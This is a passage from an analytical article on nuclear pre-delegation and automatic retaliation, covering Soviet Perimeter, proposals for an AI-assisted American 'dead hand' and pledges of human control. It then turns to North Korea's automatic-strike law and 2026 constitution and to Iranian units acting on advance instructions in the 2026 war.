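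A real explosion without a full-scale attack is a harder case. According to an interview that Podvig cites, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they might have judged it an accident. But if one explosion, such as an accident with a Soviet weapon, had destroyed the leadership in Moscow during a crisis, those leaders could not have made that judgment. The sensors would have correctly detected the explosion, the link would have been dead, and the crew's checklist would not have told them to check how large the attack was. Korobushin said the system would launch every remaining missile. American orders had the same flaw until Johnson changed them in 1968.

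Podvig writes that the designers of the wider Soviet command-and-control system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target doesn't cover a crew that follows its instructions correctly but is wrong about the war. The false alarms that occurred didn't involve explosions, and a manned Perimeter probably made a rash launch less likely in such cases. The risk it added came from rarer events that nobody could test.

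### How much silence proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why the bunker needed more than one sign of an attack. Imagine a crisis in which the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night is 1 percent. Contact with the General Staff fails after 80 percent of attacks, and through faults and mistakes it also fails on 2 percent of nights without one. (All these figures are invented.) The probability of an attack, given silence, is then

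0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.008 ÷ 0.0278, or about 29 percent.

Out of 100,000 such nights, 1,000 bring an attack, and the line goes dead on 800 of those. It also goes dead on 1,980 of the 99,000 peaceful nights. A crew that launched whenever the line went dead would therefore be wrong about seven times in ten, even though the line fails on only 2% of peaceful nights.

An added blast sensor might detect 90 percent of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1 percent of peaceful nights, whether or not the line is working. It would then go off during 720 of the 800 real silences and only about two of the 1,980 false ones. Silence and a blast signal together would mean an attack 99.7 percent of the time, which counts in Perimeter's favour.

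It depends on the sensor and the communications line failing for unrelated reasons. A fire in a shared power supply, or an earthquake that breaks a cable and shakes a seismic detector, could affect both. If such common causes raise the sensor's false-alarm rate to 10 percent on nights when the line is already dead, the sensor gives 198 false confirmations instead of two, and the probability that a confirmed attack is real falls to about 78 percent. Each instrument might still perform excellently in separate tests.

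Using several kinds of sensor helps distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear explosion, because an earthquake produces no flash or radiation. But the accidental nuclear explosion described above would set off all the sensors.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1 percent. If the chance of an attack that night were 0.1 percent, the 78 percent would drop to about 26 percent. Korobushin's assurance that the system stayed off outside a crisis therefore matters as much as the quality of its sensors. Leaving it on through years of peace would have allowed many more chances for a coincidence, during a period when a real attack was far less likely on any given night.

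### A deterrent that nobody announced

Press accounts of a nuclear strategy directive that President Carter signed in 1980 suggested that the United States might target Soviet leaders and command centres early in a war. Korobushin told Hines that such an attack would have been futile because Perimeter would still have retaliated. But an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter had no reason to think the attack would be futile.

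The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which the Soviet Union builds an automatic doomsday device and fails to announce it in time. Some Soviet officials understood the need to announce such a system. The proposal for a fully automatic mode included notifying the adversary when the leaders switched it on, presumably to discourage a strike on Moscow. When the leadership rejected that mode, the notification plan was dropped too. Podvig finds that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its retaliation procedures to the United States, and doubts that Washington would have believed an explanation.

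That doubt seems justified. The Independent reported that when Blair described the system in October 1993, other specialists thought his claim unlikely but not impossible, even though the Cold War was over and the claim came from an American expert. A Soviet announcement during a crisis would have looked much more like a bluff.

Secrecy helped protect the radio bunker and the rocket sites, which an enemy could have targeted if it had known about them. It also didn't reduce the benefit that Yarynich described, because only the Soviet leaders had to know about Perimeter for it to calm them. The system may therefore have done a good deal to restrain Moscow while doing almost nothing to deter Washington.

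### Perimeter since the Cold War

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still modernising Perimeter and keeping it on combat alert. Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that upgrades were continuous, and that he was no longer sure whether the final control was a button, a key or some other switch. Peck reports in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said some years later that Perimeter was functioning and had even improved. Perimeter therefore most likely still exists, but its current sensors, rules and crew are secret.

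Changes elsewhere in Russia's nuclear posture may affect Perimeter's role. Russia's published nuclear doctrine of 2020 allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and the 2024 version extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons. Podvig thinks the basic procedures are probably unchanged and that the new wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. If Russian leaders came to rely on launching before impact, Perimeter would be a backup in case they acted too slowly, rather than a reason to delay launching.

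Russian politicians now also talk openly about Perimeter. In July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Donald Trump of the Dead Hand in a social media post. Trump responded the next day by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between when an attack is detected and when it arrives. They feared that a president would soon have too little time to understand a warning, choose a response and get the order out. They proposed a system, perhaps using artificial intelligence, that would detect an attack, select from responses the president had approved beforehand,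 and direct the forces.

Despite the name, this system differs from Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. To fire before the incoming missiles land, it has to act on warning data, while the president may still be alive and reachable. It therefore gives up the blast sensor, which provided most of the protection against a mistaken launch in the example above, and relies on the kind of evidence that produced the Soviet false alarms of 1978 and 1983.

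That September, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then the Pentagon's head of artificial intelligence, rejected the idea. He was enthusiastic about military AI in general but thought nuclear command had to remain a human decision. Luke O'Brien, an army officer, replied in War on the Rocks that the United States should not build a dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin repeated their case in the same journal in 2024.

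One objection, as Guerra (2024) points out in *Modernizing Arms Control*, is that there are hardly any records of real nuclear attacks for a machine to learn from, so developers would have to rely on simulations that contain untested assumptions. AI systems have become far more capable since 2019, but greater capability does not make up for the missing records.

A missile submarine at sea can survive an attack on Washington and retaliate days later, so the United States does not have to decide within minutes in order to retaliate. The submarines still need a valid order, however, and Lowther and McGiffin identified a real weakness in the link between the president and the forces. Better communications or narrow pre-delegation could address that weakness without a machine that decides on warning. Guerra reports that some experts have lost confidence in America's ability to strike back as the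 arms race with China has deepened, and thinks an American dead hand could become a reality for that reason.

### What the pledges of human control leave open

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the American government had already made the broader promise that a human would remain involved in every action critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out.

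In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress included a statement of policy that the use of AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order takes deliberate human action. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a stricter bill in 2023 to deny federal money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Guerra supported the bill partly as a way to signal to China without making concessions over Taiwan. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended.

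In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which urged governments to keep humans in control. The United States and Russia voted against it. The Lima statement is not a treaty, and it neither defines human control nor provides for inspections. Biden left office two months after making it, so in late 2026 its force depends on whether Trump and Xi choose to honour it. Neither Russia nor North Korea was a party to it, and a 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's command system.

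None of these texts deals with pre-delegation. Eisenhower's commanders and a Perimeter crew following a checklist would both have satisfied the Lima wording, because they are human. Even the automatic version that Akhromeev rejected might satisfy it, since a leader who switched it on could argue that a human had made the decision a few hours in advance. To exclude these cases, a pledge would have to specify who must make the decision and require them to make it after the attack has begun.

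The Lima statement also doesn't cover warning systems. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that a government can keep people involved in the decision and still use AI to process early-warning data. It reports that some Chinese experts also want AI to suggest responses, while others fear that an enemy could deceive it. The American promise of 2022 is broader because it covers actions that inform the president, but having a human approve a machine's summary of the radar and satellite data may satisfy it too.

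Combining data in this way can remove the independence that made the second sensor valuable. If one model interprets both the satellite images and the radar tracks, a single error in that model can make both appear to show an attack. The president would see two confirmations and might trust them as much as in the 99.7 percent case, when the true figure was closer to 78 percent or lower.

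## North Korea's law on automatic nuclear launch

On 8 September 2022, North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, replaced a less detailed nuclear law of 2013 with a published law that threatens an automatic nuclear response. Under it, North Korea is to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack puts the command and control system of its nuclear forces "in danger". The strike would follow a plan drawn up beforehand. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an article on 38 North, an American website about North Korea, quotes the main passages. Soviet officials once proposed telling their adversary about an automatic nuclear response, but their leaders dropped both the proposal and the system.

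Another clause of the same article gives Kim Jong Un "monolithic command" and "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. A further clause creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions about those weapons. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, notes in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the targets of the automatic strike include the place where the attack originated and the enemy's command centre.

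The law also sets five conditions for using nuclear weapons, listed in CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. One is a nuclear or conventional attack on the leadership or the nuclear command body that has happened or is imminent, so Kim could order a strike before any attack had taken place. The automatic clause covers the case where he may be unable to give an order, but it requires only an attack that endangers the command system, so it could apply while Kim was still alive and in touch with his forces. This trigger is much looser than Perimeter's, which included nuclear explosions.

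### What the 2026 constitution adds

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026. South Korea's unification ministry obtained the text and released it in early May. North Korea put the full text on a state website only in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* found that the two versions largely match. The differences it lists concern the Cabinet and lay judges.

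In the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim. He "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization". The 2023 constitution gave him command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. The institute's commentary once uses "should" instead of "may", which would make delegation a duty, but its translation has "may", and the Korea JoongAng Daily also describes a power to delegate.

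Article 89 does not provide for an automatic strike. It also sets no conditions or time limit for delegation, and does not limit the organisation to retaliation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) interprets it as an option to delegate a counterstrike in a crisis, which is plausible, but the translated sentence is broader. If Kim died before delegating authority, Article 89 alone would not authorise the organisation to fire.

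Several news outlets nevertheless reported that the constitution now required an automatic strike if Kim was killed. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* and Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* both relayed this claim from a Telegraph report. International Business Times UK's *Launch to Whom?* quoted the "automatically and immediately" sentence as the "revised Article 3", but the sentence comes from Article 3 of the 2022 nuclear law. Reuters had quoted it in September 2022, in an analysis that appeared as The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes the same mistake in its headline but attributes the sentence correctly in the text. The error makes a threat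 from 2022 look like a reaction to the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026.

### The plans against Kim

About ten years before the law, South Korea began developing Kill Chain, a plan to strike first if a North Korean nuclear attack appears imminent. Lee (2022) lists its targets as missiles, mobile launchers, fixed installations and command and control systems. Reuters adds that they may include the senior leadership. The other two parts of the strategy are missile defence and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan to strike the leadership and the main military facilities.

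Yoon Suk-yeol, who became South Korea's president in May 2022, put new emphasis on Kill Chain and spent heavily on stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles for it. Seoul and Washington both say they do not seek to change the North's government by force, but Reuters reports that both have war plans that imply strikes on its leaders. In 2017 the Trump administration denied planning a limited "bloody nose" strike on the North, but according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, it was privately updating plans for a decapitation strike. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) notes that the allies have also simulated such a strike in joint exercises. Kim cited Kill Chain by name in his speech on the new law. South Korea's current president, Lee Jae Myung, has tried to lower tensions, but *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that Kim has not responded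 in kind.

Kill Chain and the automatic clause could trigger each other, causing inadvertent escalation. Suppose Kim fears an attack and orders his crews to fit warheads to missiles and disperse them. Smith and Bernstein (2022), in *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*, a study for the US Defense Department finished a month before the law, point out that such preparations would probably give the earliest and clearest warning of a North Korean attack. South Korea might then bomb the North's command posts to prevent a launch, which would meet the condition for the automatic strike. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, warns in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the two doctrines of striking first could collide in this way.

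### Who or what would fire

"Automatically" could refer to a standing order that officers carry out. Smith and Bernstein, who interviewed more than 20 specialists, compare this arrangement to a button on Kim's desk. Kim prepares an order in advance and sends it if he fears that an attack is about to remove him from command. Officers then launch whatever weapons are available at targets assigned beforehand. Until a crisis, warheads and missiles probably stay in separate places under separate chains of command, so that nobody but Kim can use them.

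The 2022 article in 38 North, a follow-up to that study, concludes that the law largely adopts this model. The evidence is mostly in the law's wording, which refers to a plan decided in advance and does not pass launch authority to a successor. Kim has also replaced senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests that he would not trust them to make the decision themselves.

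This reading doesn't explain how North Korea would retaliate if only Kim can send the order and a missile kills him without warning. For the strike to be automatic, someone else must be able to send the order, or officers must already hold it and be allowed to fire if they hear nothing. *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) reports that North Korea regularly rehearses tactical nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command nodes in the South, and that these drills show skill in authenticating orders. The drills are good evidence that crews can check an order and carry it out, but it is unknown what they would do if no order came.

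Another possibility is that a group of officials would decide. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Reuters in 2022 that he expected the system to rely on "organizational steps". For example, the ruling party's First Secretary might confirm that Kim was dead, which would release the weapons. Little supported this at the time, because the law gave the command organisation only an assisting role, which Jun expected to remain nominal. Article 89 is much better evidence, because under it Kim's authority may pass to what appears to be the same organisation.

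A committee would suit Kim better than a named successor. Smith and Bernstein argue that naming a successor would create a rival centre of power, and that the successor might choose survival over retaliation. They suggest offering a successor a "golden parachute" in return for restraint. Committee members could be tempted in the same way. The committee would also have to be away from Kim when the missiles landed, and launch crews would have to recognise its orders as genuine.

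Lee, writing in the APLN commentary after the 2022 law, considers it excessive to read delegation into the automatic clause and thinks North Korea will try to build a technical system like Perimeter in the long term. But Lee cites no equipment or test and acknowledges that North Korea's early-warning system is weak. Most of the specialists Smith and Bernstein interviewed doubted that a "dead hand" would be viable for North Korea, though Smith and Bernstein do not rule one out. Panda also thought one unlikely for the time being. Kim called for military uses of artificial intelligence at the party congress in 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, but that is not evidence of an automatic launch system.

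Smith and Bernstein saw some signs that Kim would give a few elite units with short-range missiles advance authority to fire, while keeping control of the missiles that can reach Japan or the United States. Some of their interviewees imagined missile submarines leaving port at the first sign of a crisis, with orders to fire unless a "no-go" message arrived within a set time. Under that rule, jamming the submarine's radio would trigger the attack. Other interviewees thought Kim would find this too risky.

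### Deterrence with a vague trigger

In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda explains that the clause is meant to warn the United States and South Korea not to assume they can escape retaliation by killing Kim, or by cutting him off from his forces with bombs or a cyberattack. This threat can deter an attack even if the arrangements for carrying it out are unreliable. Han puts the arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026. If a surprise attack destroyed or disabled nine-tenths of 60 weapons, six would remain, and the attacker would have to be very sure that nobody could fire them.

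Smith and Bernstein warn, however, that Kim might feel safe enough to start more crises if he is confident that his forces would retaliate. The Institute for the Study of War has the same worry about Article 89.

The law's weak point is its trigger, an attack that endangers the command system. In a limited conventional war, a single bomb on a headquarters could count as such an attack, and modern air campaigns usually begin with these targets. A cyberattack on communications could also count. Smith and Bernstein suggested hitting communication lines early in a crisis to stop Kim from passing authority down. Since September 2022, doing so has risked setting off the strike it is meant to prevent.

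The clause requires a hostile attack, so an ordinary equipment failure does not satisfy it. But an officer whose screens go blank may not know whether the cause is a failure or an attack, as in the Thule failure of 1961. Jun expects North Korea's safety systems to be "suboptimal by any standards" and warns that the clause raises the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication. The published wording also does not specify how much damage counts as danger or who decides.

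Some vagueness helps deterrence, because a precise threshold would tell an enemy how far it could safely go. But the threat is hard to believe when the damage is small. A week after the law passed, the allies promised an "overwhelming and decisive response" to any nuclear attack, and Kim would be unlikely to risk that over a hacked network. While he is alive and in contact, he can ignore the clause. Davenport also doubts that a law from a largely symbolic legislature would constrain the government.

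The danger is therefore greatest when Kim is out of reach and his officers have only the plan to follow. They would have no one to tell them that the attack was limited or had stopped. Smith and Bernstein ask who would issue the ceasefire order, which the quoted parts of the law and the constitution do not specify.

Even so, Smith and Bernstein rank a standing order that Kim issues only late in a war as the least dangerous arrangement for the United States and South Korea. Kim would be focused on his own survival and would keep everyone else away from the weapons. They rank advance authority for front-line units as the most dangerous. If they are right, the delegation clause in the constitution deserves more attention than the automatic strike that made the headlines. They also think allied statements influence Kim's choice. A threat to end his regime after any nuclear use encourages him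 to keep the decision to himself, while talk of Kill Chain encourages him to delegate early.

### A working plan or a warning

Analysts disagree about how much of this exists in practice. Most of the specialists interviewed before the 2022 law thought North Korea's statements about nuclear command were aspirational. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean government institute IFANS, says that the law contains little new but that its command provisions make North Korea's preparations for nuclear war more credible. Han argues that Seoul and Washington should not treat the constitutional changes as purely symbolic.

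According to the 2026 article in 38 North, Article 89 very probably just made public what North Korea had planned for years, including in the 2022 law. The Institute for the Study of War considers it a new model and the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear authority. It links the change to Kim's dispersal of nuclear weapons, since mobile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with headquarters. The wording is new, as the 2022 law referred to assisting Kim, not acting for him. But North Korea could have secretly planned for delegation before announcing it, and the institute accepts that nobody knows whether Kim would delegate in practice.

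The clause is plainly a warning, and the strike drills suggest that North Korea has part of a working plan to act on it. Evidence is missing for the step that would make the strike automatic, in which an attack on the command system triggers a launch without Kim's involvement.

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli strike, part of a joint operation with the United States, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Bulin reports that about 40 senior military figures also died. He suggests that North Korea changed its constitution in response to the strike and to the American capture of Venezuela's president in January. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call", according to Financial Express. Lankov thought the policy might already have existed unofficially, and that North Korean officers would probably obey an order to retaliate.

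The parliament acted 23 days after Khamenei's death, so the timing is consistent with a response to the attack on Iran. However, 38 North believes that the published constitution combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so Article 89 may have been adopted before the attack. The automatic clause was certainly adopted before it.

The killings therefore changed how seriously people took the danger more than they changed the rules. The allies were planning and rehearsing decapitation in 2022, but by March 2026 the United States and Israel had done it to another government, which gave Kim a much stronger reason to make sure that somebody could fire after his death. Iranian units went on fighting under instructions they had received in advance, which showed that killing a leader may not stop his forces. The attack did not test whether declaring an automatic strike deters an enemy,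 because Iran had no nuclear weapons and had made no such declaration.

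## Iran's units acting on advance instructions in 2026

Iran spent about two decades preparing to keep fighting after an attack on its leaders. Its plan, known as mosaic defence, gives provincial commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps the means and the authority to fight without orders from Tehran. The Guards exist alongside the regular army and control the country's ballistic missiles. They answered directly to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

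The plan grew out of the 2003 Iraq war, when Saddam Hussein's army, which depended on Baghdad for orders, collapsed within about 26 days of the American invasion. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) credits the plan mainly to Mohammad Ali Jafari, who ran the Revolutionary Guards' strategic studies centre in 2005 and had Khamenei's approval. Jafari commanded the Guards from 2007 to 2019 and reorganised them into 31 provincial commands.

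The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) says that each command has its own intelligence, weapons stocks and command system, and can call up the Basij, a volunteer militia. Provincial commanders can make their own decisions when they lose contact with Tehran, says Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. But Nadimi describes a system for resisting an invading army. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) likewise says that the plan takes full effect only against a land invasion.

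Authority to fire missiles at other countries goes much further than authority to defend a province, where an officer's mistake mostly harms Iran, because a mistaken shot at Dubai can bring another country into the war. Carvalho and Rego trace the authority to fire at other countries to the war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iran learned that missile and drone units fight better if they can launch without senior approval. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) found that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack of 28 February 2026, so mid-ranking officers could attack neighbouring states.

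Reza Talaeinik, the deputy defence minister, said that the Guards had also prepared for the loss of commanders by having each one name successors three ranks deep. Outside observers would find it hard to distinguish succession from pre-delegation, because a unit that keeps firing after its general dies may be following either earlier instructions or orders from his replacement.

Iran has not published the instructions, so outsiders do not know which targets they listed or when they expired. Mohan finds no strong public evidence that the Guards had ever rehearsed with all 31 commands cut off from Tehran at once.

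### The first two days

On 28 February American and Israeli forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours. They killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff and Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Guards.

Iran fired back the same morning. Massa (2026), in *Iran responds to USA and Israel with ballistic missile launches*, reports that the first salvo at Israel came at 9:10 a.m. Italian time, or 11:40 a.m. in Tehran. Iran began launching toward the United Arab Emirates almost as soon as the fighting started, according to Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026). In June 2025, when Israel killed senior Iranian commanders at the start of a 12-day war, Iran did not respond until that night.

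The speed of the response suggests that the attack was the trigger. An officer with orders to fire when bombs fell could start immediately, but one who first had to confirm that headquarters was gone would have needed time to call and wait for an answer. Alternatively, a surviving commander may simply have given the order.

By the end of the day Iran had fired at American bases in Bahrain, the Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar and Jordan, and launched 20 barrages at Israel. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) also lists drone strikes on Kuwait's international airport, a hotel in Dubai and residential buildings in Dubai and Bahrain.

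The barrages at Israel were small, reportedly two to four missiles each. Overwhelming an air-defence system requires many weapons to arrive together, which is hard to arrange when units cannot communicate. Over the following day Israel faced only four barrages. The Institute for the Study of War thought that the bombing of launchers and missile stores had limited Iran's fire, and that damage to the command system might have too. It saw little sign of coordination, noting for instance that a single drone reached Israeli airspace without an accompanying missile wave.

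Meanwhile Iran fired far more at its neighbours. By 1 March the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain had reported intercepting a total of 969 drones and 307 ballistic missiles.

### Two drones at Duqm

Oman had mediated the nuclear talks between Iran and the United States and was the only Gulf monarchy to condemn the attack on Iran. Nevertheless, two drones hit Oman's commercial port at Duqm on the morning of 1 March. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, found that one struck workers' accommodation and injured a foreign worker, while debris from the other fell near fuel tanks.

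The tanker *Skylight* was also hit off Oman's Musandam peninsula that day. The US Treasury had sanctioned the ship in December, accusing its managers of moving Iranian petroleum products (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Guards claimed to have struck three American- and British-linked tankers on 1 March. If the *Skylight* was one of them, the Guards had probably damaged a ship that served Iran's own oil trade.

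Asked about Oman on Al Jazeera the same day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said, "What happened in Oman was not our choice," according to the transcript in Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026). He acknowledged wartime pre-delegation, describing military units as "in fact independent and somehow isolated" and saying they were acting on "general instructions" given to them in advance.

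Araghchi also said that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. Unless that warning came before the war, somebody in Tehran could still reach at least some of the units. Mohan quotes Araghchi as saying that the units "could not be reached directly", but those words seem to come from a commentator's paraphrase. The extent of the units' isolation is therefore less certain than later accounts suggest.

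In a post on X that day, Araghchi presented the same arrangement as a strength. He wrote that bombing the capital had no effect on Iran's ability to fight, and that mosaic defence let Iran decide when and how the war would end. That is hard to reconcile with units choosing targets against the government's wishes.

### Did Tehran disown an attack it had ordered?

Iran had a reason to blame isolated units, since it wanted to keep Oman as a mediator. The Middle East Forum article argues that the wider campaign was under central command, because leaderless units would have fired sporadically. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the Emirates on the first day and attacked three other Gulf states within hours.

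The scale of the salvo shows planning, but officers could have fired the same salvo from a plan they already had, even if no one in Tehran was alive to order it. The scale is therefore evidence against the claim that units improvised, but much weaker evidence against Araghchi's claim that they were following instructions written earlier.

The attack on Duqm fits such an instruction. The US Navy has had regular access to the port since 2019, and it can handle the ships that carry military vehicles. An order to hit ports that serve the American navy would cover Duqm unless it made an exception for Oman. The attack was also tiny compared with those on the Emirates. If the unit was following such an order, it did what its instructions allowed, the fault lay with whoever wrote them too broadly, and any escalation would be accidental.

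The attacks continued, and Iranian officials gave several different explanations. On 3 March drones hit a fuel tank at Duqm, the second attack on the port in three days according to Arab News (2026). The General Staff denied that day that Iran had struck Omani territory, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026), although Araghchi had in effect admitted it. After drones struck fuel storage at the port of Salalah on 11 March, Iran's wartime headquarters denied responsibility and called the attack "suspicious", as Shafaq News' *Iran rejects responsibility for Oman port fuel tank attack* (2026) reports. Two days later a drone attack killed two people in Sohar.

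Two more drones struck Salalah on 28 March, injuring a worker and damaging a crane. This time the Guards said they had aimed at an American support vessel a considerable distance from the port. Oman's foreign ministry said nobody had claimed the attacks on its territory, according to Arab News' *Oman says no party has claimed responsibility for attacks on its territory*.

The contradictions suggest that ministers and generals were not coordinating what they said, since a government running a deniable campaign would probably have kept to one story, but they are not evidence of who ordered the attacks. A loosely written instruction explains the first strike on Duqm better than an order from Tehran does. The attack of 28 March is hard to explain by units being cut off from headquarters, because by then headquarters could name the target its forces had supposedly been aiming at. ACLED (2026),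 which tracks armed conflicts, found that Iran targeted Oman less than any other Gulf state, so the armed forces may have observed some limits even in the opening days.

### The president's order to stop

On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries for strikes on them. The Star (2026) reports that he attributed the strikes to "fire at will" instructions, which units followed after the bombing had killed their commanders. On 6 March, he and the two other men who had temporarily taken over the supreme leader's duties had decided to order an end to attacks on neighbours unless an attack on Iran came from their territory.

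Missiles and drones were still flying toward the Gulf states that day. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) took this as a sign that the political leadership did not fully command the armed forces. Units might have missed the order because their links were down, but the armed forces' spokesman, General Abolfazl Shekarchi, was in contact with Tehran and still did not support it. He contradicted the president, insisting that Iran had hit only countries that gave the United States space to attack it. After conservatives protested, Pezeshkian soon recast his apology as concern for people in distress, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*.

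The order therefore ran into a problem of authority, which better radios would not have solved. In his instructions, Eisenhower assumed that authority would return to the president once anyone could reach him. In Iran, the man the Guards had obeyed was dead, and they had never obeyed the president, who took over part of his role.

Most of the evidence from March onward suggests that generals in Tehran were directing the war. Ahmad Vahidi took over the Guards on the day Pakpour died, and within five days a security official told Reuters that Vahidi attended every high-level meeting. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March, but he was badly injured. According to Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026), he mostly approved what the generals had decided.

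In April, opposition media reported that Pezeshkian had accused Vahidi and Ali Abdollahi Aliabadi, the head of the General Staff, of "unilaterally" escalating strikes on the Gulf states. The Institute for the Study of War cites this report as a sign of Aliabadi's influence. If the report is accurate, Pezeshkian was blaming the country's two most senior generals for the kind of strikes he had publicly attributed to units without commanders.

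A dispute over the Strait of Hormuz in April followed the same pattern. Araghchi declared the strait "completely open" on 17 April, but the Guards' navy attacked several merchant ships the next day. Fortune (2026) attributed the mixed messages to friction between competing centres of power. The Institute for the Study of War judged that Vahidi's circle had probably taken control, at least temporarily, of the military response and the negotiations.

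Regional commanders may still have had real autonomy at the start of the war. RUSI's *How the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps has tightened its grip on Iran* (2026) quotes Antonio Giustozzi as saying that they acted without waiting for orders after the first bombings had killed their superiors. Iran seems to have begun the war with a delegative system and moved toward an assertive one within weeks, as the generals in Tehran took back control.

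### What dispersal gained and cost

Iran kept firing for almost six weeks after losing its supreme leader and many of its top commanders. Unlike Iraq's forces, Iran's did not collapse, which is the best evidence so far that pre-delegation can defeat a decapitation attack.

Dispersal probably does not fully explain why Iran coped better in 2026. Mosaic defence was already twenty years old when Israel attacked in June 2025, and it did not prevent confusion then. Carvalho and Rego point out that the Israeli attack surprised Iran, whereas Iran could see the American build-up before the 2026 war and had time to prepare. Iran also had named successors, and its new leaders quickly established themselves.

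The advance instructions also could not make up for lost missiles or launchers. Iran fired hundreds of missiles in the first 48 hours of the war but only a few dozen a day about a week in. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that dispersed units are harder to find and destroy, but less effective because they cannot achieve "critical mass". The New York Times reported in late March that Iran still found it hard to coordinate retaliation because commanders had been killed.

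Some of the fire went toward countries that Iran had little to gain from attacking. Turkey, a NATO member, reported intercepting an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones at an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Either incident could have resulted from a navigation error or an officer's choice, and the governments under fire had no way to know which. They had to decide how to respond to an attack that might have been a mistake, and they had little reason to trust an apology from Tehran while more drones were arriving.

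Strikes on the Gulf states also hardened those governments against Iran. Before the ceasefire, ACLED found growing agreement among them that Iran must make real concessions, and Qatar was among those demanding reparations. If Iran's generals ordered most of these strikes to make the Gulf states press for peace, the result was inadvertent escalation by central command, and dispersed command contributed little to it.

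### Whether the units obeyed the ceasefire

Donald Trump announced a ceasefire on Tuesday 7 April. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the Emirates all reported attacks on the morning of 8 April, well after the ceasefire had officially begun. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) raised the possibility that decentralised Iranian units would be difficult to stop. The United States seems to have found it easier to stop its own attacks, as at least one B-52 bomber returned to its base in England still carrying its weapons.

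ACLED instead describes the attacks as a response to the bombing of an oil refinery on the Iranian island of Lavan. If so, the units knew about the ceasefire, and somebody decided to retaliate despite it.

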